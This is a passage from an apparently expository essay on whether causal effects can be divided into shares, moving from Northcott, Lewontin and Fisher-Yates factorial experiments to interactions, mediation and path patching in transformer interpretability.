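Northcott agrees with Lewontin about the analysis of variance but not about individual cases. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (2008), he defines the strength of a cause as

E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W)

where E is the level of the effect, C1 is the actual state of the cause, C0 is a stated alternative and W is the background, which must be the same in both terms. A noising effect fits this definition, with the clean value as C1, the corrupted value as C0 and the rest of the clean run as W. In his later paper *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (2012), Northcott says explicitly that interaction does not make such strengths ill defined. It means only that the same cause can have a different strength in each background.

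Northcott's 2006 paper applies the definition to a 145 cm corn plant with the best of three strains and the best of three fertilisers. The plant's genes have a strength of 145 cm compared with no genes at all, and so does its environment compared with one in which nothing grows. But the plant's strain has a strength of 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains, while its fertiliser has a strength of 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilisers. Northcott uses these figures to explain why genes and environment can seem inseparable and yet one can seem more important. Both impressions are right, but they rest on comparisons with different alternatives.

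There are also alternatives to Northcott's definition. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, derives several measures from different sets of possible requirements. He favours one closely related to Northcott's, the difference that intervening on the cause makes to the probability of the effect.

Anyone who replies this way concedes that a cause has no single strength, and that separate strengths need not sum to the joint effect. Northcott accepts both points. He calls it a mistake to imagine "a fixed pie of causal credit" and gives Waterloo as an example. Assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone, each army made the whole difference between victory and no victory. This would hold even if the British had ten times as many soldiers, so counting soldiers is no better a way to assign shares than measuring mortar.

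Northcott and Lewontin therefore disagree less than they seem to. Lewontin wants biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment, and Northcott's strengths are differences between entries in such a table. Northcott's definition lets us still ask how much difference a cause made, but it does not provide the fractions that Lewontin says do not exist.

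### The reply from explicit rules

Someone who needs fractions can still adopt a rule for calculating them. Northcott's rule divides a cause's strength by the total level of the effect, which gives 40% for genotype and 50% for soil in the case of the 100 cm plant. The rule is clear and these percentages apply it correctly, but they are not shares of a whole, and in AND, with "off" as the alternative, each part gets 100%.

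Other rules make the shares add up to the total effect. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each factor its average effect over the two orders of adding them. Genotype 2 adds 10 cm if it comes before the rich soil and 40 cm if it comes after, so it receives 25 of the 60 cm, and soil receives 35. If the researcher always counts genotype first, genotype receives 10 cm and soil 50. If soil always comes first, genotype receives 40 cm and soil 20. All three divisions sum to 60 and fit the same four heights, so no further measurement of these plants could show which is correct.

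A purpose outside the experiment may justify choosing one way of dividing the effect. Courts may have to divide the cost of a harm among several people who caused it, and Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines whether they could do so by comparing the importance of causes. A legal rule can be fair or workable even if no fixed amount of the harm came from each person. Similarly, an even division may be useful for ranking the components of a network. But the 25 cm that even division assigns to genotype is not a prediction, because changing the genotype alone changes the plant's height by either 10 or 40 cm.

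Using a rule to assign shares thus means accepting that the causal facts alone do not determine them. Lewontin's claim is right in that form, but it is not a reason to stop calculating shares. A researcher who reports that an attention head accounts for 30% of a behaviour has to state the rule as well as the baseline.

Another option is to leave part of the result undivided. The gardener could credit 10 cm to genotype, 20 cm to soil and the remaining 30 cm to the two together. Northcott also rejects this option, objecting that the size of the joint part would depend on an arbitrary choice of which causes to single out, and that the method treats each cause as having the same strength in every context.

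## The view that interactions should be measured as effects of their own

For about a century, statisticians have reported part of an experiment's result as due to several causes in combination, a practice Northcott objects to. They estimate the interaction as another effect, alongside the separate effect of each cause. This requires experiments that vary several causes together.

### One question at a time

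Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, called it "wholly mistaken" to think that "only one question should be asked at a time" in a field trial. *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (Speed, 1990) explains that the statistician Ronald Fisher was replying to Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, who had given this advice the same year. Fisher suggested that nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", and often gives no answer to a single question until the experimenter has raised another topic.

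Fisher's colleague Frank Yates developed the method further. In *Complex Experiments* (1935), he imagines that farmers have begun growing a new crop. One team tests fertilisers on a single variety while another compares varieties under a single fertiliser treatment. After three years the second team recommends a different variety from the one the first team tested, so nobody knows whether the fertiliser results apply to it. The second team has the same problem, because it did not use the fertiliser treatment that the first team now recommends. A factorial experiment avoids this by growing every variety with every treatment.

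### An experiment with three fertilisers

Yates works through a real factorial experiment on peas, in which each of three fertilisers (nitrogen, phosphate and potash) was either present or absent. This gives eight combinations, each tested on three small plots. The table shows each combination's total yield in pounds.

| | Neither phosphate nor potash | Phosphate only | Potash only | Phosphate and potash |
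|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without nitrogen | 154.3 | 163.0 | 156.0 | 151.5 |
| With nitrogen | 191.3 | 173.8 | 164.0 | 163.1 |
| Gain from nitrogen | 37.0 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

Suppose an experimenter had added one fertiliser at a time to unfertilised plots of peas. Nitrogen would have increased the yield by 37.0 lb, phosphate by 8.7 and potash by 1.7, for a total of 47.4, but all three together increased it by only 8.8 lb. Another experimenter might have started with all three and left out one at a time. The losses would have been 11.6 lb for nitrogen, −0.9 for phosphate and −10.7 for potash, for a total of zero. Neither would have noticed that their total differed from the combined effect, because measuring that effect requires both plots with all three fertilisers and plots with none, and each experimenter had only one of these.

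Some of these differences may come from the soil. Plots with one or three fertilisers were in different blocks of the field from plots with none or two, so a figure such as 37.0 lb includes any difference between the blocks. Averaging over phosphate removes this problem. Nitrogen then adds 47.8 lb over six plots without potash and 19.6 lb over six plots with it. Yates finds that even this difference could be due to chance. He points out that if it were real, an experimenter who tested nitrogen only with potash, and potash only with nitrogen, would correctly reject potash but wrongly dismiss the benefit of nitrogen as "quite trivial".

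Repeating a patching run on the same prompt gives the same output, without the random variation that uneven soil adds to a field trial. Even a small interaction is therefore a fact about the network's response to that prompt. Chance matters only when researchers generalise to other prompts.

Factorial experiments also use the data more efficiently. All 24 plots help measure the average effect of nitrogen, since 12 have it and 12 do not, and the same 24 plots do the same for phosphate and potash. Three separate trials of eight plots each would compare only four plots with four, so they would need 72 plots in total to match the factorial experiment's accuracy. In practice the gain is smaller, because an experiment with many combinations has to cover less uniform soil. For a similar choice with 54 plots, Yates estimates that the factorial design would still be 50% more efficient.

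These figures apply to an effect averaged over all combinations of the other factors. If nitrogen does much more without potash than with it, the experimenter will want the two effects separately, and each estimate uses only half the plots. Yates also describes a design that saves even more effort by assuming there are no interactions. Someone weighing seven light objects on a scale with an unknown zero error could weigh each one alone and take an eighth reading with the scale empty. Weighing the objects in well-chosen groups, also eight times, cuts the variance of each estimate to a quarter. The groups follow the same pattern as the eight fertiliser combinations, with three objects taking the place of the fertilisers and the other four the place of their interactions. This works because weights add; if they did not, the estimates for those four objects would also include the interactions.

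### Inclusion and exclusion

The interaction of two factors is their joint effect minus their separate effects. To extend this to any number of factors, let y(R) be the result when exactly the factors in the set R are on. The effect that belongs to a set T as a whole is

e(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × y(R)

where the sum runs over every subset R of T, including T itself and the empty set, and |T| is the number of factors in T. For two factors this is the interaction formula for the four runs. For nitrogen (n), phosphate (p) and potash (k) together, it is

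e(npk) = y(npk) − y(np) − y(nk) − y(pk) + y(n) + y(p) + y(k) − y(none)

Each term is what remains of a joint effect after we subtract the terms for all smaller sets. This is an example of the principle of inclusion and exclusion. Adding the terms back together recovers the original result. For peas with all three fertilisers, the calculation is

154.3 + (37.0 + 8.7 + 1.7) − (26.2 + 29.0 + 13.2) + 29.8 = 163.1

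where 154.3 is the unfertilised yield, the first bracket has the separate effects, the second has the three pairwise interactions (all negative), and 29.8 is the three-way interaction.

Measuring interactions as separate effects partly answers Northcott's objection that such a division treats each cause as equally strong in every context. The objection would hold if someone reported only 37.0 lb as nitrogen's effect. But the interaction terms describe how that effect varies. With phosphate present, it is 37.0 − 26.2 = 10.8 lb, as in the table.

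Northcott's other objection, that the size of the joint part depends on which causes we single out, is harder to answer. The interaction of nitrogen and phosphate is −26.2 lb without potash but +3.6 lb with it. The difference, 29.8 lb, is the three-way interaction, which this experiment cannot separate from the difference between the blocks. If it were real, an experimenter who never varied potash would report one of the two figures as "the" interaction, depending on whether the field contained potash. An interaction can therefore depend on context, just as a separate effect can. To remove this dependence completely, a researcher has to include every factor that matters, and each one doubles the number of combinations.

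Yates can usually stop at interactions among a few factors, because he expects interactions among many to be absent or smaller than the experimental error. He even uses those larger interactions to estimate that error. He bases this expectation on experience with crops, which is not evidence about how the parts of a trained network behave.

### Direct, indirect and interactive effects

Epidemiologists and social scientists use a similar division when a treatment has part of its effect through an intermediate variable, which they call a mediator. For example, suppose a training course raises a person's hourly wage from 20 to 30 euros, partly because it leads to a certificate. With the certificate but not the skills, this person would earn 22 euros, and with the skills but not the certificate, 23. The certificate alone adds 2 euros and the skills alone add 3. The remaining 5 euros depend on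 having both:

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect + interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this decomposition from VanderWeele (2013), who built on earlier work by Robins and Greenland (1992), and apply it to transformers. The change from the corrupted to the clean input is the treatment, the patched component is the mediator, and the component's bypass is the direct route. Let Y(b, m) be the output when the bypass has value b and the component has value m, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

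denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

direct effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

The sum of the three is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0), the total effect of changing the input. If we add only the denoising effect and the interaction, Y(0, 1) and Y(0, 0) cancel, which leaves Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). This is the noising effect, so

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

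To measure a treatment's direct effect on one person, a mediation study would have to give the treatment while keeping the mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so investigators need extra assumptions to estimate such effects. Networks avoid this difficulty because patching produces the required combination directly.

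In a residual stream, the bypass for an attention head is the stream before the head's layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. If r is this total and h is the head's own output, later layers receive only the sum r + h. The four runs combine each value of r, clean or corrupted, with each value of h. Every component adds its output to a stream that already contains something, so every component has a bypass it may interact with.

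The equation is true of any four numbers, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments can measure how large the interaction is. It can be large; for example, one mover head in GPT-2 small has a denoising effect of 2.58 but a noising effect of only 0.29.

### What makes an interaction large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a formula for the size of the interaction. Let z be the value of the residual stream after the component has written to it, and let Ψ(z) be the resulting output. Switching the input from corrupted to clean shifts the component's output by a vector δM and its bypass by a vector δB. If z is z′ in the corrupted run, its values in the four runs are z′, z′ + δM, z′ + δB and z′ + δM + δB, the corners of a parallelogram.

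The denoising effect is the change in Ψ along one side, from z′ to z′ + δM. The noising effect is the change along the opposite side, where the bypass is clean. They differ only if the slope of Ψ in the component's direction changes as the stream moves in the bypass's direction. A second derivative measures such a change of slope, and adding it up over the whole parallelogram gives

interaction = δMᵀ H̄ δB

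Here H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, the table of all its second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore at most the length of δM times the length of δB times the greatest curvature of Ψ anywhere in the parallelogram.

For example, suppose the component and its bypass each contribute a single number to a total, which later layers square. The total starts at 0, and the component changes it by 1 and the bypass by 3. The output is 0 with neither change, 1 with only the component's, 9 with only the bypass's and 16 with both, so the interaction is 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6. The second derivative of a square is 2 everywhere, so the formula also gives 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. If both changes are halved, the interaction falls to a quarter of its size, 1.5.

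An affine function is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. If Ψ is affine over the parallelogram, its second derivatives are zero, so there is no interaction, however much the component and the bypass change. There is also no interaction if the change of input leaves either of them unchanged.

Later layers can be nonlinear without producing an interaction. If they squared the component's number and the bypass's number separately and added the results, the effects would still be additive. Similarly, transformers made by Tracr, a program that turns short pieces of code into network weights, keep each variable of the code in its own part of the stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that every interaction was practically zero in 99 of 129 such networks. Researchers use these networks to evaluate methods of finding circuits, so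 a method may do well on them even if it can't handle interactions.

The formula limits how large an interaction can be, but it doesn't guarantee that the interaction grows steadily with the change of input. Curvature in opposite directions can cancel in the average, so a larger change may produce a smaller interaction. In six heads of GPT-2 small, though, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the head's output moved.

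The formula also requires Ψ to be smooth, as it is in most current transformers. The function 10 × max(0, A + B − 1), which behaves like AND, is made of two flat pieces that meet at a sharp edge. Its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at that edge, but its interaction is 10. The definition by four runs still applies to such functions.

A small measured interaction may therefore reflect the choice of prompts more than the network. In a study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues (2020) found that noising and denoising attention heads gave nearly the same results, and assumed there was no interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the prompts in that study differed only in one pronoun, "she" or "he", which changes the component and the bypass very little. The same heads might interact strongly if the prompts differed more.

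### Sets of components

A circuit researcher who disables several components at once needs a formula for the whole group. Let L(R) be the loss of output when the researcher sets every component in R to its corrupted value in a clean run. For a single component, this is its noising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define a cross-interaction term for each set T of two or more components by applying inclusion and exclusion to these losses:

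xINT(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × L(R)

where R runs over the non-empty subsets of T. For a pair, this is L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B). Their theorem states that the loss from removing a set C is the sum of its members' noising effects plus the terms for every subset of C with at least two members. With three components,

L(A, B, C) = L(A) + L(B) + L(C) + xINT(A, B) + xINT(A, C) + xINT(B, C) + xINT(A, B, C)

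Each noising effect can in turn be replaced by a denoising effect plus an interaction. The loss then has three parts: the denoising effects, each component's interaction with its own bypass, and the interactions among the removed components.

Testing pairs may not be enough. In a three-part version of OR, the output is 10 as long as at least one part is on. Removing any one or two parts leaves the output unchanged, so all the noising effects and pairwise terms are zero. Removing all three lowers the output by 10, and the three-way term accounts for the whole drop.

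The total of the cross-interaction terms is easy to measure because it is the joint loss minus the sum of the noising effects. Dividing that total among subsets is much harder. For the eleven main and backup mover heads of GPT-2 small, it means calculating 2,036 terms. Researchers who follow this approach either stop at pairs or treat groups of heads as single components.

### Opposite signs for the same gate

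The interaction and the cross-interaction have opposite signs in the two-part networks, which can easily cause confusion:

| | SUM | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint effect of A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of the denoising effects | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Interaction | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum of the noising effects | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Cross-interaction | 0 | −10 | +10 |

In each column, the interaction is what we must add to the denoising effects to reach the joint effect of 10, and the cross-interaction is what we must add to the noising effects. A positive interaction, as in AND, suggests that the parts depend on each other, while a positive cross-interaction, as in OR, suggests that they can replace each other.

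Yates uses a third convention. He defines a factor's main effect as the average of its effects in all contexts, and he halves the interaction of two factors. On this convention, AND has main effects of 5 and 5 and an interaction of +5, while OR has the same main effects and an interaction of −5. The main effects sum to the joint effect in both networks, and only the interaction differs. He notes that these definitions assume an additive law that is "provisionally imposed by the statistician" and not contained in the data.

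In a larger network, the sign of a component's interaction no longer determines the sign of its cross-interactions. The interaction compares the component with its whole bypass, but a pairwise cross-interaction compares it with one other component while the rest stay clean. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found two kinds of heads that both have positive interactions but whose cross-interactions with the same group of heads have opposite signs. Papers that report an interaction should therefore state its formula alongside it.

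### Whether denoising gives a "pure" effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, a term also used by Robins and Greenland, and by VanderWeele, whom they follow. They describe it as the effect that passes only through the component, and the noising effect as that same effect combined with the interaction. Denoising therefore seems to be the better measure of what a component does by itself.

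To test this, we can swap the two inputs. The Colosseum prompt and the Louvre prompt are both ordinary sentences, and a researcher may just as well ask how the model gets "Paris" from the second as how it gets "Rome" from the first. Suppose the Louvre prompt now counts as clean and the Colosseum prompt as corrupted, with the output measure unchanged. To denoise a component, the researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and sets the component to its Louvre value. This is exactly the run that was called noising before, and the result is the old noising effect with its sign changed:

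new denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1) = −(old noising effect)

Similarly, the new noising effect is the old denoising effect with its sign changed. The interaction stays the same because the swap only reorders its four terms.

In AND, the choice of reference greatly changes the pure effect of A, even though the network and its four outputs stay the same. With "off" as the reference, the pure effect of A is 0 and all 10 units belong to the interaction. With "on" as the reference, the pure effect of A is −10.

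The name is partly apt, because denoising does keep the change of input from reaching the output through the bypass. But the bypass still carries its corrupted value, and later layers respond to the component in the presence of that value. A denoising effect is therefore measured in one particular context, just as a noising effect is. The terminology also varies between sources. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that Pearl (2001) used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity they call pure.

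Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one reference. In the indirect object task, some heads detect a repeated name, so a corrupted prompt without one is a reasonable reference for the absence of their function. The denoising effect then measures what one component can do when the others lack the input they need, and the noising effect measures what the network loses without that component when the others work normally. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ranking heads by denoising effect leaves out heads that matter only in combination. They recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic and do not propose replacing one ranking with the other.

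### Dependence on the output scale

Swapping the inputs does not affect the interaction between a component and its bypass, but changing the scale of the output can. Fisher met this problem in a 1923 analysis of potato trials, written with Mackenzie. Speed notes that Fisher tried a multiplicative model as well as an additive one. Factors that multiply a result interact when we measure the result directly, but are additive when we take its logarithm. The smooth version of AND, with outputs of 10, 5, 5 and 2.5, has an interaction of 2.5. On a logarithmic scale the interaction is zero, because switching on A doubles the output whether B is on or off.

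For language models, the choice is often between the logit difference and the probability of the right answer. If only two answers are possible, a logit difference of d corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d). Suppose A and B each add exactly 2 to the logit difference, so that they are additive on that scale. The interaction in probability then depends on where the logit difference starts:

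| Logit difference (neither, A only, B only, both) | Probability of the right answer | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, −2, 0 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.12, 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2, 0, 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.88, 0.98 | −0.28 |

A and B do the same thing in all three rows, but they seem to need each other in the first and seem partly redundant in the last. This is because the curve that turns logit differences into probabilities bends upwards below a probability of 0.5 and downwards above it. Ψ in the curvature formula includes the output measure, so the interaction includes this bending as well as the curvature of the layers.

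Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. If A has an effect in one state of B and none in the other, as in AND and OR, no rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can make the two additive. The same is true if A's effect reverses direction when B changes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of stomach infections in which alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger adults and prevent it in older ones. No scale for the risk of infection would give alcohol the same effect in both groups.

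The logit difference is usually the better choice for research on how a network works. It is a mostly linear function of the final residual stream, so it adds little curvature, and an interaction measured on that scale is more likely to come from the layers under study. Someone who wants to know how often a model will answer correctly needs the probability instead, and an interaction that arises only in the conversion from logits to probabilities then matters as much as any other.

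## The view that contributions can be isolated by route

A component's score combines its effects along every path to the network's output. An attention head, for example, may affect the logits both directly and through later heads that read its output. Some researchers therefore assign effects to paths instead of components, hoping that each path has a definite effect even when a component has several.

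### Direct and relayed effects

The two small networks below each have three components, A, B and D. A and D are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and B comes after them.

| | RELAY | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|
| Value of B | 5A | 2A + 3D |
| Output | 2B + 6D | 6A + 2B |
| Noising effect of A | 10 | 10 |
| Noising effect of B | 10 | 10 |
| Noising effect of D | 6 | 6 |
| Effect of A directly | 0 | 6 |
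| Effect of A through B | 10 | 4 |
| Effect of D directly | 6 | 0 |
| Effect of D through B | 0 | 6 |

In RELAY, A affects the output only through B. In SPLIT, A also affects the output directly, and B also passes on a signal from D. On the clean input, B is 5 and the output is 16 in both networks. All three noising effects match, and so do the denoising effects, because both networks are weighted sums. A researcher who patches one component at a time can't tell these networks apart, since a change to A spreads along every route at once.

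To separate the routes, we have to stop the change from spreading. To measure A's direct effect in SPLIT, we set A to 0 but hold B at its clean value of 5. The output falls from 16 to 10, a loss of 6. To measure the relayed effect, we let only B receive the corrupted value of A. B falls to 3, and with A still at 1 the output is 12, a loss of 4. In RELAY, the same two tests give losses of 0 and 10.

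A later component may relay an earlier one's signal, or it may amplify or partly cancel a signal that also reaches the output directly. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to separate these contributions.

### Path patching in a transformer

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for attention heads. The researcher chooses a sender, the head whose influence is in question, and a receiver, the place where that influence should arrive. The procedure then takes four passes through the network:

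1. Run the corrupted input and record every head's output.
2. Run the clean input and record the same outputs.
3. Run the clean input again with the sender at its corrupted value and every other head held at its clean value. Save what the receiver gets.
4. Run the clean input once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the saved value. Let everything after it compute as usual.

The fall in the logit difference measures the effect of the connection from sender to receiver. The other heads are fixed in the third pass, so the change cannot reach the receiver through them. They can change in the fourth pass, so the result includes every route from the receiver to the output.

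If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. The receiver can also be the query, key or value input of a later head. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what it copies, so the test can show which of these the sender influences. Wang and colleagues found their name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the logits in this way, using the heads found in one round as receivers in the next.

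Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute in the third pass, so what they call a direct effect passes through no other attention head but may pass through several MLP layers. A researcher who also held the MLP layers fixed would measure fewer routes and could get a different number for the same head.

### Unrolled networks

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f and g, that each add their output to a running sum. With input x, the sum after the first layer is x + f(x), and the output is

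output = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

The input appears four times, once for each path. One path skips both layers, one passes through f only, one through g only, and one through f and then g. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues unroll the network by giving each path its own copy of the input:

output = x₁ + f(x₂) + g(x₃ + f(x₄))

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test the path through both layers, the researcher corrupts x₄ and leaves the other copies clean. Ordinary patching of f would corrupt x₂ and x₄ together.

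Unrolling lets a researcher test a claim that only certain paths matter by giving the corrupted input to every other path and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In induction, a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. According to the usual explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and induction heads in the second layer use this mark to find B and copy it.

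They scored each set of paths by how well it preserved the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, on each token. A score of 100% means the loss stayed the same on every token, and 0% is the score for corrupting every path through the induction heads. The simplest version of the usual explanation scored 28.2%. Adding paths over several rounds raised the score to 73.5%. Some added paths carried information from more than one preceding token. Others supported what seems to be a second function of one induction head, which is to raise the predicted probability of words from earlier in the text, whether or not the preceding word matches.

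### Paths that meet at a nonlinear step

Unrolling separates the inputs of the paths, but the paths still meet later in the network. Suppose that in the unrolled formula f doubles its input, g squares its input, and x is 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. The output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Path | Loss if only this path is corrupted | Gain if only this path is clean |
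|---|---|---|
| Past both layers (x₁) | 1 | 1 |
| Through f only (x₂) | 2 | 2 |
| Through g only (x₃) | 5 | 1 |
| Through f, then g (x₄) | 8 | 4 |
| Sum | 16 | 8 |

The first two paths join the others only in the final sum, so each has the same effect in both tests. The last two meet inside g, which squares their total, so the effect of each depends on the other's state. Neither column sums to 12. Paths are therefore additive if they meet only where the network adds, but may interact if a nonlinear step follows their meeting point.

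The problem is most extreme when paths combine like the inputs to an AND. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. One path runs from "Nobel" through the head to the neuron, and the other runs from "Peace" straight to the neuron. Suppose the neuron adds 10 to the logit difference if both signals arrive and nothing otherwise. Noising either path alone then removes all 10, just as noising either input to an AND removes its whole output, so isolating the paths does not divide the 10 between them.

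Path patching can still show whether "Peace" matters as an input to the head, to the neuron or to both. It can also find where the two signals combine, which a list of component scores does not show.

Trained networks show similar dependence. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main mover heads in GPT-2 small, the direct effects of other heads changed, and one head that had lowered the logit difference began to raise it. The induction results are harder to interpret. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupted the paths that the simplest explanation omits, first separately for the values, queries and keys of the induction heads, and then all together. The separate corruptions left 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% of the behaviour unexplained, a total of 133.9%, but the joint corruption left only 71.8% unexplained. Interaction could cause this difference, but so could opposite changes in loss on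 the same token, even if the paths were additive, because the measure ignores the direction of each change.

The result also depends on which paths a researcher tests together. If f(x) is close to −x, the path through f cancels the path that skips it. Each has a large effect when tested alone, but corrupting both with the same input changes almost nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that such a pair is unimportant for the inputs tested, though it may matter for inputs where the cancellation fails. They also describe a network whose output is a majority vote among identical parts. Any set of paths that includes a majority of the voters passes the test, even if it leaves out voters that work just as well. A good score therefore shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but the omitted paths may also contribute.

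### The recanting witness

Path effects raise another difficulty in studies of people. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate it with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics. It can also cause headaches, which lead patients to take painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not.

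Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. We then need the same patient's pneumonia status both with AZT, for the direct effect of pneumonia on survival, and without AZT, for its effect through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a recanting witness because it takes different values on the two routes, like a witness who changes their story. The same question about painkillers does not cause this problem. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we need only the headaches the patient would have had without AZT.

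A recanting witness is a variable that the treatment affects along an included route and that leads to the outcome by both an included route and an excluded one. Avin and colleagues prove that when such a variable exists, even the results of every possible experiment may not determine the effect along the included routes. Their proof uses two imaginary populations, each with three equally common types of people. The table gives the value of the witness, R, for each type without and with treatment.

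| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 without, 1 with | 1 without, 1 with |
| Type 2 | 1 without, 0 with | 1 without, 0 with |
| Type 3 | 1 without, 0 with | 0 without, 0 with |

In both populations, R is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people, so no trial can distinguish the populations. Suppose two routes lead from R to an outcome that always occurs if either route carries a 1, and occurs half the time if neither does. To find the effect along one route, we must send R's treated value along that route and its untreated value along the other. In the first population, everyone has a 1 on one of the routes, so the outcome always occurs. In the second, people of type 3 have 0 on both routes, so the probability of the outcome across the population is 5/6.

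Linear models can avoid this problem. Their effects add, so the investigator needs only the average of R in each condition and does not have to know which values belong to the same person.

Recent statistical work handles the problem by adding assumptions or redefining the effect. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes an approach that assumes certain variables are independent across the treated and untreated situations, which an experiment cannot check directly. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) defines the effect of interest with the witness held throughout at the value it would have under treatment. The witness then has a single value, but the effect leaves out every route through it.

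### What a network makes computable

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that transformers contain many recanting witnesses, because the earlier outputs that a component reads also travel past it in its bypass. A researcher who sets a component to its corrupted value and leaves its bypass clean is treating the earlier stream as corrupted on one route and clean on the other. In the unrolled example, f is the witness when x₄ is corrupted and x₂ is clean.

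A network researcher can still compute the path's effect exactly for a given pair of inputs. The researcher saves both values of f and sends one along each route, which is like looking up each person's R both with and without treatment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the output of their unrolled network corresponds to the path-specific effect defined by Judea Pearl, one of the researchers behind the AZT example.

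But an exact number can still depend on context. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyses a treatment that affects an outcome by four paths through two intermediate variables, one of which affects the other. It defines the four effects by switching the paths from treated to untreated one after another, so they sum to the total effect. In a human study, one of the intermediate steps requires a recanting witness, so investigators cannot find two of the four effects without stronger assumptions.

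A network researcher can compute all four exactly, which solves the problem of the recanting witness, but where the paths interact, the results still depend on the order in which the researcher switches them. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, whichever path the researcher corrupts first has an effect of 10, and the other has an effect of 0.

### The cost of testing routes

The number of paths grows exponentially with the network's depth. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP layer. In each block, a path can pass through one head or skip them all, then pass through the MLP layer or skip it. That gives 26 options per block and about 10¹⁷ paths in total. This count excludes the different token positions and the three inputs of each head. Researchers therefore test connections between senders and receivers. Each connection covers many full paths, but testing them still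 takes a lot of compute in larger models.

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) describes Accelerated Path Patching, a method meant to reduce computation by discarding unpromising heads before path patching begins. It scores each head in two ways. The first score combines the size of the head's weights with its activity. The second replaces activity with the difference in activity between the clean and corrupted inputs, which favours heads that respond to the task. Path patching then runs only on heads selected by either score.

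Across four models and five tasks, the first stage removed 56% of the heads on average, and the whole procedure needed about 60% to 93% less computation. With all other heads set to their corrupted values, the resulting circuits restored an average of 70.4% of the original logit difference, compared with 76.0% for circuits found by ordinary path patching. The gap was larger in some cases, such as the indirect object task in GPT-2 large. There, ordinary path patching found 193 heads that restored 92.6%, while the faster method found only 92 of these heads, which restored 68.3%.

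The first stage scores heads without testing how they work together, and path patching cannot recover a head that this stage has discarded. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that pruning overlooks interactions between heads. Their experiments also don't consider MLP layers as possible parts of the circuit, although some tasks, such as recalling facts, depend heavily on them.

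## The view that interactions should be divided so that contributions sum

When two paths affect the output only in combination, testing them one at a time does not divide their effect between them. To assign a share to each path or component, a researcher has to choose a rule for dividing the effect. The most widely used rules satisfy completeness, meaning that the contributions sum to the change in output from the baseline.

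### The case for completeness

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes completeness as a check that a method accounts for the whole output. The paper considers it clearly desirable when people use the output as a quantity, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. If contributions are complete, a researcher who knows those of some components also knows how much of the output the rest account for. Noising effects don't allow this. In AND they sum to 20, so an effect of 10 could be taken as half of the behaviour or all of it.

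Completeness alone allows many divisions. In AND, the contributions could be 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or even 100 and −90. Supporters of completeness therefore add conditions chosen so that only one division meets them all.

### The Shapley value

The best-known rule of this kind is the Shapley value from game theory, which for the plants was a factor's average effect over the two orders of adding genotype and soil. With more parts, the average covers every possible order. For a network with n parts, part i receives

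φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [Y(S and i) − Y(S)]

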